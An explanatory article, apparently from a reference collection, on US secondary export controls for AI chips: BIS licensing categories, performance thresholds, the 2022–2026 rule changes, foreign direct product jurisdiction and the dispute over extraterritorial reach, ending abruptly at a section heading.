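# Secondary export controls and the choice between US and Chinese AI supply systems

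## What AI supply systems and export controls are

Export controls are a state's rules on which goods, software and technology may leave its territory and who may have them afterwards. Since 2022 the United States has used them to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips from China. Those chips pass through companies in many countries before reaching users, so the US rules also bind firms in places such as Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Brazil. A secondary export control is a restriction that one state places on what companies in a third country may do with goods or services, in order to limit another state's access to them. The term is descriptive, and US law does not define it. Here, a third country is any country other than the United States and China.

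An AI supply system is the set of linked chips, servers, hosting, software, models and support that one country's companies provide for building and running AI. US officials usually call it a "stack", as in the title of a 2025 presidential order on promoting exports of the "American AI Technology Stack" (reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*). China has its own supply system, and both countries want others to build on theirs.

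### The layers and their suppliers

An AI supply system is built on chips, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs suit AI because the work consists mainly of multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU does many such multiplications at once. Chip designers often have another company make their chips. Nvidia, for instance, sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The chips also need very fast memory close by. Most AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which has an unusually wide connection to the processor, and this memory is a bottleneck. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the computing speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips at 16-bit precision doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

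Server makers then build the chips into machines, data-centre operators supply buildings, power and cooling, and cloud companies rent out the computing power by the hour. AI developers train models on it. The last layer, support, includes the programming tools and engineers without which the hardware is of little use. The main suppliers in late 2026 are these:

| Layer | US-aligned suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
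|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei (the Ascend series), Cambricon |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel | SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron | CXMT |
| Servers | Dell, Supermicro, HPE | Inspur, Huawei, Lenovo |
| Data centres | Equinix, Digital Realty, the large cloud companies | GDS, VNET, the large cloud companies |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance |
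| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI |
| Software tools and support | Nvidia (CUDA) and the cloud companies | Huawei (CANN) and the cloud companies |

Several "US-aligned" suppliers are foreign. The US system depends on Taiwanese factories and South Korean memory chips, which is one reason US rules had to apply to foreign companies from the start.

The US system is also far larger than the Chinese one. Nvidia alone takes 81% of the world's revenue from data-centre chips, according to IDC, a market researcher cited in Tom's Hardware's *America's AI chip rules keep changing* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told the same outlet that for most buyers the alternative to US chips is no AI chips at all. That may be too strong for buyers with modest needs. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), Tang and Tran write that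 Nvidia's H200, then one generation behind the company's best chip, has more mature software, better networking in large clusters and more performance per watt than Huawei's Ascend chips. They add that the gap narrows when engineers tune a Chinese system closely.

A buyer can technically combine layers from US and Chinese suppliers. A bank in Jakarta, for example, can run a Chinese model on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud. The tightest link is between chips and software tools, because programmers must rework code written for Nvidia's CUDA before it runs well on Huawei's hardware. Whether a buyer can mix suppliers for the other layers depends mostly on price, trust and law.

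### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces most US export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under BIS guidance, a seller determines whether a sale needs a licence by checking what the item is, where it will finally go, who will use it and for what.

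How much the other answers matter depends on the item. The EAR list sensitive products in numbered categories and give a reason for controlling each. A residual class called EAR99 covers widely traded consumer and industrial goods. The two categories that matter most for AI are 3A090 and 4A090. Category 3A090 covers advanced chips, with the most powerful in paragraph a, a band just below them in paragraph b, and high-bandwidth memory in paragraph c. Category 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain such chips, so a seller can't avoid the controls by putting the chip inside a server first.

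For the destination, the seller looks up the reason for control on a chart of countries. BIS also sorts countries into groups, and the chip rules rely on three of them:

- Country Group D:1 contains countries that raise national security concerns.
- Country Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology.
- Country Group D:5 contains countries under a US arms embargo.

A country can belong to several groups, and China belongs to all three. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that "China" includes Hong Kong for these purposes. The chip rules list Macau separately, alongside group D:5.

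A sale can require a licence because of the user, even if the item and destination alone would not require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies, institutions and people, and its guidance says that in most instances a licence is needed to reexport or transfer anything subject to the EAR to them. Steinfeld notes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* (2025) that BIS can add names without first inviting public comment. It added Huawei in May 2019 and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, in December 2020. The chip rules also take into account the buyer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain. A data-centre firm registered in Malaysia counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Shenzhen. End-use controls depend on what the item will be used for, so a part that needs no licence for an office computer may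 need one for a supercomputer.

If the sale needs a licence, the seller applies, and officials judge the application under a review policy that BIS has set in advance. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse the licence unless the applicant can overcome that presumption. Under "case-by-case review", they weigh the facts of each sale. BIS can therefore open or close a trade by changing the review policy while keeping the licence requirement. For AI chips, the applicant must also submit a purchase order and state the total computing power involved, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. BIS then generally limits the licence to the quantity on the order.

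These controls also apply after the first sale, to reexports and in-country transfers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines a reexport as, among other things, the shipment of an item subject to the EAR from one foreign country to another. Its *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* defines an in-country transfer as a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

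Suppose a distributor in Singapore sells fifty servers with H200 chips to a company in Kuala Lumpur. Even if no American takes part and the servers never enter the United States, the sale is a reexport of a 4A090 item, because the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to many foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Since 19 November 2026, sending such items to Malaysia has required a licence. The sale is exempt if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files the necessary reports. If the parent is Chinese, the US government will probably refuse the licence. If the buyer later passes the servers to another firm in Malaysia, that is an in-country transfer, and the same licensing checks must be repeated.

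### Measuring a chip

The thresholds in 3A090 rest on a number called total processing performance, or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). The industry counts this as two operations, hence the 2 in the formula. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. Datasheet speeds already count both operations, so they only need to be multiplied by the bit length.

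For example, Nvidia advertises about 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the H200, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip zeros in the data. BIS counts the speed on ordinary data, which is half as high, at 989.5 trillion. The H200's TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, which matches the figure in *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by the infrastructure company Introl.

Paragraph a of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and the H200's TPP is more than three times that threshold. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density threshold stops buyers from getting round the TPP limit with many small, efficient chips. Paragraph b covers data-centre chips that fall outside paragraph a but have either a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at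 least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

Nvidia designed a chip called the H20 to stay below these limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under the limit of 2,400. Its density is about 2.9, below the limit of 3.2. Measured by TPP, the H200 is 6.7 times as powerful as the H20, close to the factor of six that Tang and Tran report. TPP is a theoretical peak, though, and leaves out memory, which matters a great deal when a finished model answers users' questions.

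### The controls from 2022 to 2026

Steinfeld, writing in 2025, observes that the US had virtually no controls on chip technology for China less than a decade earlier. Early controls, such as the listing of Huawei, targeted single companies. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) targeted a whole country's access to a technology. It required licences for advanced chips and the computers that contain them, and for certain items going into Chinese supercomputers. The original threshold for requiring a chip licence depended partly on how fast the chip exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia reduced that speed and continued selling the modified chips, the A800 and H800, to China.

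The October 2023 revision closed that gap. BIS replaced the old paragraph of 3A090 with simpler paragraphs a and b, which use TPP and performance density as the tests, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). More important for third countries, BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies anywhere whose ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. From then on, a data centre in Abu Dhabi needed US permission for its chips even if it had no Chinese customer. In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to the controls and, by Steinfeld's count, more than 140 names to the Entity List.

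In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for the most powerful chips worldwide, with easier or harder terms depending on a country's tier, and included the first controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. BIS put off the compliance date so that companies could study the rule and comment. A second January rule required chip factories and packaging firms to presume that certain advanced chips belonged in 3A090.a unless they had approved evidence to the contrary.

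The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. The replacement was slow to come. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told Tom's Hardware that companies with data centres already running carried on largely as before, but that nobody could plan new ones with confidence. The administration withdrew another draft in March 2026.

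Meanwhile the US government loosened its rules for China itself, after first tightening them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that even the H20 now needed a licence, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from such chips in China, under a deal rather than a published regulation.

The terms for the H200 were more elaborate. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that the government would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) followed on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants had to meet a long set of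 conditions, of which these are the main ones:

- Exports must not delay any order from a customer in the United States or take factory capacity away from US users.
- The total computing power of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to US customers for use in the United States.
- The buyer must screen its customers, and the applicant must name certain remote users, including those in China or with a Chinese parent.
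- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment on US soil.

TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and sending them through a laboratory in the United States also let the government charge a 25% import tariff, as Tang and Tran explain. They cite an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's own factories would make in 2026. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The smaller gap would apply only if officials approved the sales, because the chips still need a licence.

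The January rule eased the policy only for exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau, and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations elsewhere. On paper, a Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one in Malaysia.

In July 2026 the commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of chips had reached China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By then the Chinese government had become the obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries in August and reported that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips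 to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). But some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. US permission had been worth much less than the January estimates implied because buyers also needed Chinese permission.

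### From "AI" to "SI", and the November 2026 rule

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence". Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), another law firm's note, explains that SI incorporates the existing statutory definition of AI, and that earlier statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording until amended. An "advanced SI semiconductor" in a new export rule is therefore an AI chip, and the term does not imply superhuman ability.

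The first major chip rule to use the new vocabulary took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) (the "remote access rule") controls chips in any data centre worldwide that supplies much computing power to companies from China and other D:5 countries. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule and its worldwide licence requirement. Instead, licences are again required for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, and now also for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

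The United States has no arms embargo against any of those five. BIS chose them because it sees a higher than normal risk that chips sold there will be diverted to users it has not authorised. Tom's Hardware notes that Malaysia and Thailand had attracted data-centre investors partly because they welcomed the money and were outside the US restrictions on China. Being outside those restrictions also made them attractive to smugglers. Companies there now need US permission even for chips intended only for local customers.

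## How US law reaches goods and companies outside the United States

When a Malaysian company buys AI chips made in Taiwan, the buyer, the seller and the factory may all be outside the United States. The US government still claims authority over the sale, because American technology went into making the chips. The claim has several legal bases, which differ in what they cover.

### What makes an export control secondary

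In a secondary export control, one state tries to limit what another can obtain by imposing rules on companies in a third country. Four other kinds of restriction look similar.

An ordinary export ban binds sellers inside the country that imposes it. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales is an ordinary control because the Bureau of Industry and Security applied it to chips leaving the United States for China.

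A reexport control applies when an item moves from one foreign country to another, whoever moves it. It works as a secondary export control when it binds a foreign company, such as a Singaporean distributor shipping servers from Frankfurt to Shanghai. If a Californian company ships its own servers along the same route, that is also a reexport, but the rule binds an American company. Some secondary controls apply even when no item moves, for instance when a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer.

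Under secondary sanctions, the US Treasury can penalise a foreign bank for dealing with a sanctioned party even if the deal involves no US goods, money or people. It usually does this by cutting the bank off from the US financial system. Export controls, by contrast, normally apply only to items under US jurisdiction.

Nvidia may make a distributor agree by contract not to resell its chips in China, but only Nvidia can enforce that term, and it doesn't bind a later buyer who never signed. Public rules can bind that buyer. Under the November 2026 remote access rule, as Morrison Foerster point out, whoever holds the chips can need a licence for a new use even if they had no part in the original sale.

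Sorted this way, the main US rules on AI chips look like this:

| US rule | Whom it binds | Secondary export control? |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case review of H200 exports to China (January 2026) | Exporters in the United States | No |
| Licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they operate (November 2023) | Sellers anywhere | Yes, if the seller is in a third country |
| Presumption that certain advanced chips are AI chips (January 2025) | Chip factories and packaging firms | Yes, for those in third countries |
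| Licence requirement for Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (November 2026) | Sellers anywhere, and buyers who pass the chips on | Yes, for foreign companies, because the aim is to stop diversion to China |
| Control on data centres that serve Chinese companies (November 2026) | Sellers and data-centre operators anywhere | Yes, for those in third countries |
| Limits on Americans' support for chipmaking in China (October 2022) | US citizens, residents and companies | No |

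BIS has confirmed that the requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applies, according to a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The AI Diffusion Rule had moved part of this older requirement to another section of the regulations. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, exporters could not tell whether the requirement had lapsed too.

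### Origin

An item is "subject to the EAR" if BIS has jurisdiction over it, but BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* explains that this status alone does not create a licence requirement. For example, a laptop made in Texas and now in Nairobi is subject to the EAR, but its owner can usually sell it to a neighbour without a licence. A seller first determines whether the item is subject to the EAR and, if it is, whether the particular sale needs a licence.

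The simplest basis for jurisdiction is origin. US-origin items are subject to the EAR wherever they go, so a machine built in Oregon remains under US jurisdiction after ten years and three resales in Vietnam. The same applies to technology such as design files. Everything inside the United States is also subject to the EAR, including goods passing through from one foreign country to another. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export even if the technology never leaves the United States.

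The rule covering US-origin items does not reach most AI chips, because TSMC and other manufacturers make them abroad. The EAR also exclude software and information that the owner has published without restrictions, which should exempt an AI model whose developer lets anyone download it.

The rules also left a gap for rented computing power. BIS concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in Malaysia that nobody could have shipped to it without a licence. BIS narrowed this gap in November 2026 with the control on data centres.

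### American content and the de minimis rule

A foreign-made product can also become subject to the EAR because of the American parts inside it. The de minimis rule exempts products that contain only a little controlled US content. The manufacturer calculates the share like this:

Controlled US share (%) = 100 × value of controlled US-origin content ÷ value of the foreign-made product

For most destinations, including China, a foreign-made product is exempt under the de minimis rule if controlled US content makes up 25% or less of its value. The limit is 10% for the few countries under the strictest US controls, such as Iran and North Korea. Both the content and the product are valued at market prices. BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines* explain that "controlled content" generally means US-origin items that would themselves need a licence, or a licence exception, to be sent to the product's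 final destination.

Suppose a company in Penang sells a measuring machine for $100,000. The machine contains $40,000 of American parts, of which $22,000 worth would need a licence to be exported to China. The controlled share is 22%, so under this test the company can ship the machine to China without involving BIS. If the controlled parts cost $26,000 instead, the machine would be subject to the EAR. The same machine can be exempt for one destination but not another, because the limit and the parts that count both depend on where it is going.

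The calculation leaves out technology and source code used to design or produce hardware, because they don't count as incorporated in the hardware. If engineers in California design a chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, the design may account for much of the chip's value but adds nothing to the controlled share.

BIS has also removed the exemption for some products. Certain chipmaking machines bound for China are subject to the EAR if they contain even one US-origin chip of a listed type. According to Morrison Foerster, companies can't rely on the exemption under the new data-centre control either. That control still applies to US-origin AI items after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign product.

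### Foreign direct product rules

The foreign direct product rules can cover goods that contain no American parts, because they depend on how the manufacturer made the product. BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign "Direct Product" Rules (FDPR)* (2024) defines a "direct product" as the immediate result of using a technology or piece of software.

A product can meet the production test in two ways. It may come directly from listed technology or software under US jurisdiction, such as chip-design programs. Or it may come from a factory where an essential piece of equipment is the direct product of listed US technology. The equipment can be built anywhere, and testing equipment can count as essential. A Japanese-built tester based on American technology could therefore bring a Taiwanese factory's chips under US jurisdiction.

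There is then a second test, which concerns the product's destination, use or buyer. BIS's table lists twelve versions of the rule, including some for satellites, Russia and Iran. Steinfeld notes that most of the versions date from after 2018. These matter most for AI:

| Version | Foreign-made products covered | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) | AI chips, computers containing them and related technology | Any destination in the world |
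| Entity List, footnote 1 (Huawei and related companies) | Any product | A listed company takes part in the deal, or the product will go into something it makes, buys or orders |
| Entity List, footnote 4 (companies linked to supercomputing) | Any product, with a slightly longer list of relevant US technology | The same |
| Entity List, footnote 5 | Chipmaking equipment | A listed company or certain advanced chip factories in China take part in the deal or will use the equipment |
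| Supercomputer, § 734.9(i) | Any product | Use in a supercomputer in China or Macau |

The second test generally applies if the seller has "knowledge" of the relevant facts. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that a fact is highly probable, so refusing to ask questions does not protect a seller.

The advanced computing version in BIS's 2024 text, *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covered only chips bound for the countries and companies that the October 2023 revision had placed under a licence requirement. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* extended it to every destination in January 2025. The remote access rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this extension, as Morrison Foerster stress.

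A Taiwanese-made AI chip sold to a hospital in Germany is therefore subject to the EAR, although the sale normally needs no licence. US jurisdiction matters if the hospital later sells the chip to a buyer in China. It also makes the licence requirement easier for the US government to extend. After consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five named in November 2026, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

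The Entity List versions depend on the customer, so they can cover products far below the AI thresholds. Steinfeld describes the August 2020 change for Huawei as a severe tightening. Under the current text, even an unfinished wafer from a foreign factory can be covered if Huawei ordered it. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) introduced the footnote 5 version and a related rule for chipmaking equipment. The footnote 5 version can cover a foreign machine because it contains a single chip from a factory that depends on US technology. Nearly all modern machines contain chips, so few are likely to fall outside the rule.

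A company listed by name can avoid the restrictions by trading through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign companies in which listed parties own 50% or more. It then suspended this wider rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). Unless BIS extended the suspension, the rule applies again.

The direct product rules do not cover a chip made without any of the listed US technology, software or equipment. A buyer several steps down the supply chain often cannot tell whether they cover a particular chip. BIS offers a model certificate in which a supplier declares that its product would be subject to the EAR in certain later deals. Suppliers do not have to provide one, and a buyer that receives one must still make its own checks.

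### Americans working abroad

Some rules apply to people rather than goods. A "US person" is a US citizen or permanent resident, a company organised under US law, or anyone in the United States. The EAR restrict what US persons may do anywhere in the world to support weapons of mass destruction, missiles and certain military-intelligence users. In October 2022 BIS also barred US persons from supporting, without a licence, the development or production of advanced chips at certain facilities in China.

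These limits can apply even when no item is subject to the EAR. An American engineer in Wuhan may need a licence to repair a Chinese machine with Chinese parts. Steinfeld reports that in 2022 US equipment suppliers responded within days by withdrawing their workers and no longer installing machines in Chinese factories.

But a company can avoid the limits by keeping Americans off the project. The limits also cover only fairly specific activities, and most ordinary work at a data centre in Jakarta falls outside them.

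### A server from Malaysia to Indonesia

Suppose a Californian company designs a chip as powerful as the H200. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, a Malaysian company builds it into a server, and an Indonesian data-centre operator buys the server in December 2026.

1. **The design goes to Taiwan.** The files are US-origin technology, so sending them is an export. Taiwan is not among the destinations for which the AI chip rules require a licence, and TSMC has no Chinese parent, so those rules do not stop the transfer.

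2. **TSMC makes the chip.** It is now a foreign-made product, and the American design does not count towards the de minimis share. The advanced computing version of the direct product rule covers it because it comes from US technology and US-derived equipment. At a TPP of 15,832 it belongs in 3A090.a.

3. **The chip goes to Malaysia.** This shipment needs a US licence unless an exemption applies, for instance because the receiving company's ultimate parent is American. Morrison Foerster note that BIS also kept a licence exception for manufacturers of advanced computing products, which may cover a qualifying server maker.

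4. **The Malaysian company builds the server.** Local assembly does not free the chip from US jurisdiction. The server falls into category 4A090 because of the chip inside it.

5. **The server goes to Indonesia.** This reexport needs a licence too, with the same exemption for companies that have an American parent. The seller must also find out whether the operator will rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies.

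The Malaysian seller and the Indonesian buyer must also follow their own countries' laws, because a US licence does not replace them.

Now suppose that a company in Shenzhen designs an equally powerful chip and the rest of the chain stays the same. If the designer used listed American software, the design files are subject to the EAR even before TSMC makes any chips, because § 734.9(h) also covers chip-production technology developed by companies headquartered in China. According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), there is a high probability that the designer needs a licence to send the files to TSMC. TSMC probably needs another to send the chips back.

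Shipping the chips straight to Malaysia also requires a licence. If the designer is on the Entity List with footnote 1 or 4, the factory would need a licence even for a much weaker chip.

Under the January 2025 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), factories must presume that certain advanced chips exceed the AI thresholds, even if the designer claims otherwise, unless the designer has an approved status or there is other accepted evidence. In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to the end of the year (BIS 2026). The November rule then reduced the ways to overcome the presumption for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips, so TSMC would very probably refuse the order.

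The Shenzhen company might use a Chinese factory instead. BIS considers AI chips from Chinese designers likely to be subject to the EAR wherever they are made, because either the design software or the production equipment probably depends on US technology. If nobody obtained the necessary licences, General Prohibition 10, which bans dealings in items tied to a violation, could make it unlawful for the Indonesian operator even to use the chip. The parties can apply for a licence before the Californian chip is sold, whereas an operator buying the Chinese chip has to find out whether other companies obtained licences before it was made.

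BIS is saying that chips in this class probably involve a violation, but it has not proved one for each chip. A chip designed with Chinese software and made on equipment free of the listed US technology would fall outside the direct product rules. The Indonesian operator and most lawyers advising it would struggle to prove that a particular chip meets those conditions.

### Why foreign companies obey

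A company in Jakarta with no US office has to take these rules into account in practice, because it depends on suppliers that can't ignore them. Nvidia, its distributors and the makers of its servers all need to stay on good terms with BIS, and most will stop supplying a customer that puts them at risk.

Customers can still depend on US authorisation after delivery. Under the EAR, a software key that lets a customer use a piece of hardware needs the same authorisation as the hardware. If BIS adds a data-centre operator to the Entity List after the operator has bought its servers, later keys and renewals can also need a licence. The operator would keep the servers but could gradually lose the ability to run them properly.

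An Entity List designation is also hard to challenge. Steinfeld notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) hears appeals against its own licence denials and that courts usually defer to the government on national security. BIS added 143 names to the list in four sets of revisions in 2025 and none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026). In the November 2026 rule, BIS threatened foreign companies involved in evasion with designation and temporary export prohibitions.

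Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, violators can also face criminal fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS addressed its 2025 warning about Chinese chips to companies "in the United States and abroad". It can also investigate outside the United States, although under its regulations, officials are to respect the host country's laws as far as possible.

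A US court can do little to a manager who stays in Indonesia and has no American assets unless Indonesia cooperates, though the manager would have to be careful about travel. For most companies without a US presence, losing supplies is therefore a more serious threat than US court action.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE experienced both. It had sent US-origin equipment to Iran, and in 2017 it agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $430 million. In April 2018 BIS found that ZTE had broken the settlement and cut it off from US suppliers. ZTE couldn't make its products without American parts, and within weeks it announced that its main operations had stopped. BIS lifted the ban that July, after ZTE agreed to pay another $1 billion.

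The threat therefore seems weak against an operator that uses only Chinese chips, borrows from Chinese banks and has no plans to buy from Nvidia. Such an operator has much less to lose. There are probably few of them outside China today, given Nvidia's market share, but BIS will find it harder to influence any that appear.

### The dispute over jurisdiction

International law generally accepts that a state may make laws for its own territory and nationals. Lawyers argue more about laws that govern foreigners' conduct abroad. Some states justify such laws by pointing to effects at home or threats to their security. The limits on US persons are easy to defend because they bind Americans, but the direct product rules are harder to defend because they can restrict what a Malaysian company sells to an Indonesian one.

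After BIS released the November 2026 rule, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "long-arm jurisdiction" and accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). In Xinhua's account, he did not identify a rule of international law that the US had broken. China has its own controls that apply abroad, so its objection to such controls in general is less convincing than it would be from a state without them.

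In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, including companies that used American technology under licence. The European Community objected that goods and technology have no nationality, and that a state can't claim authority over people abroad because of the goods they hold. A Dutch court ordered Sensor Nederland, the Dutch subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its goods despite the US ban. President Reagan lifted the restrictions that November, and no international court decided whether the US had been entitled to impose them.

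The US responds that it is setting conditions on access to its own technology. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) said the rule aimed to prevent companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions on American technology. On this view, a company in Jakarta can buy other technology, but it has to accept US terms if it wants American technology.

That is a good answer when a buyer knew the terms and agreed to them, as when a distributor signs for H200 servers with the export conditions on the invoice. It is also a good answer to complaints about lost supply, because a state may generally stop its own companies from selling to a customer it distrusts.

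It works less well when the connection with the United States is remote. An Indonesian company that buys a Huawei chip has not asked for American technology and may have chosen Huawei to avoid it. Someone who buys used servers may never have seen the original conditions.

The terms can also change after the purchase. Data centres that already supplied a lot of computing power to Chinese companies when the November rule appeared must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, or risk losing access to future exports. Many of them bought their chips when BIS's published view was that cloud services were not subject to the EAR, so it is difficult to say that they consented to this condition when they bought them.

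Denying supplies also depends partly on disputed jurisdiction. The US can bar Intel from selling to Huawei without claiming authority over foreign conduct, but it needs the direct product rule to stop TSMC from doing the same. Much of the Entity List's effect comes from binding foreign suppliers in this way.

The US government has sometimes reduced the conflict by letting allies control exports themselves. For one type of chipmaking equipment, BIS does not apply its zero de minimis threshold if the country of first export has its own controls on that equipment. BIS records that Japan added such equipment to its control list in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024. Companies there then answer mainly to their own governments for those exports. The direct product rule for a wider range of chipmaking equipment also exempts exports from certain partner countries from its licence requirements.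 Where no exclusion applies, complying with foreign law does not excuse a breach of the US rules, so a company facing conflicting laws may have to break one of them.

The conditions argument also can't justify everything that BIS threatened in November 2026, when it said countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions as well as new licence requirements for chips. Withholding chips from Malaysia would at least be a decision about American technology, but the US would have to defend a restriction on imports of Malaysian furniture as ordinary economic pressure.

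## Restrictions on where AI chips may come from

Most US chip controls limit who may receive American technology, but two depend on who designed or made the chip. In May 2025 BIS warned companies worldwide that buying or using Chinese AI chips could break US law, which affects, for example, a data centre in Johor that wants to buy from Huawei. Since January 2025, foreign chip factories have also had to presume that nearly every advanced chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. This affects companies such as a design firm in Penang that wants TSMC to make its chips.

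### The argument in the May 2025 guidance

BIS published its guidance on Chinese chips on 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The guidance relies on General Prohibition 10, an older rule that bans dealing in, using or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that it is tied to an export violation. BIS reasons in four steps:

1. A company from China, Macau or another D:5 country designed or made the chip, and the chip meets the limits in 3A090.
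2. The designer probably used US software or technology, or the factory used equipment derived from it. The chip is therefore probably subject to the EAR under the foreign direct product rules.
3. Someone probably needed a US licence and did not get one. A licence was likely necessary when the designer sent its files to the factory, when the factory sent back the chips, and whenever a company on the Entity List with footnote 1 or 4 took part.
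4. Anyone who knows this and then buys, sells, finances, stores, uses or services the chip risks breaching General Prohibition 10.

BIS named three chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It called the list illustrative and said it would update it as needed.

The one exception is that BIS will not take action against someone who obtains a chip solely to analyse or evaluate its technical capabilities, for instance by destructive testing. This is a promise about enforcement, not a licence, and it refers to tests of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit, or chip). It covers a laboratory that cuts open one Ascend chip, but probably not a bank that buys a rack of Ascend servers to see how well its own models run on them.

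### How well the first three steps hold up

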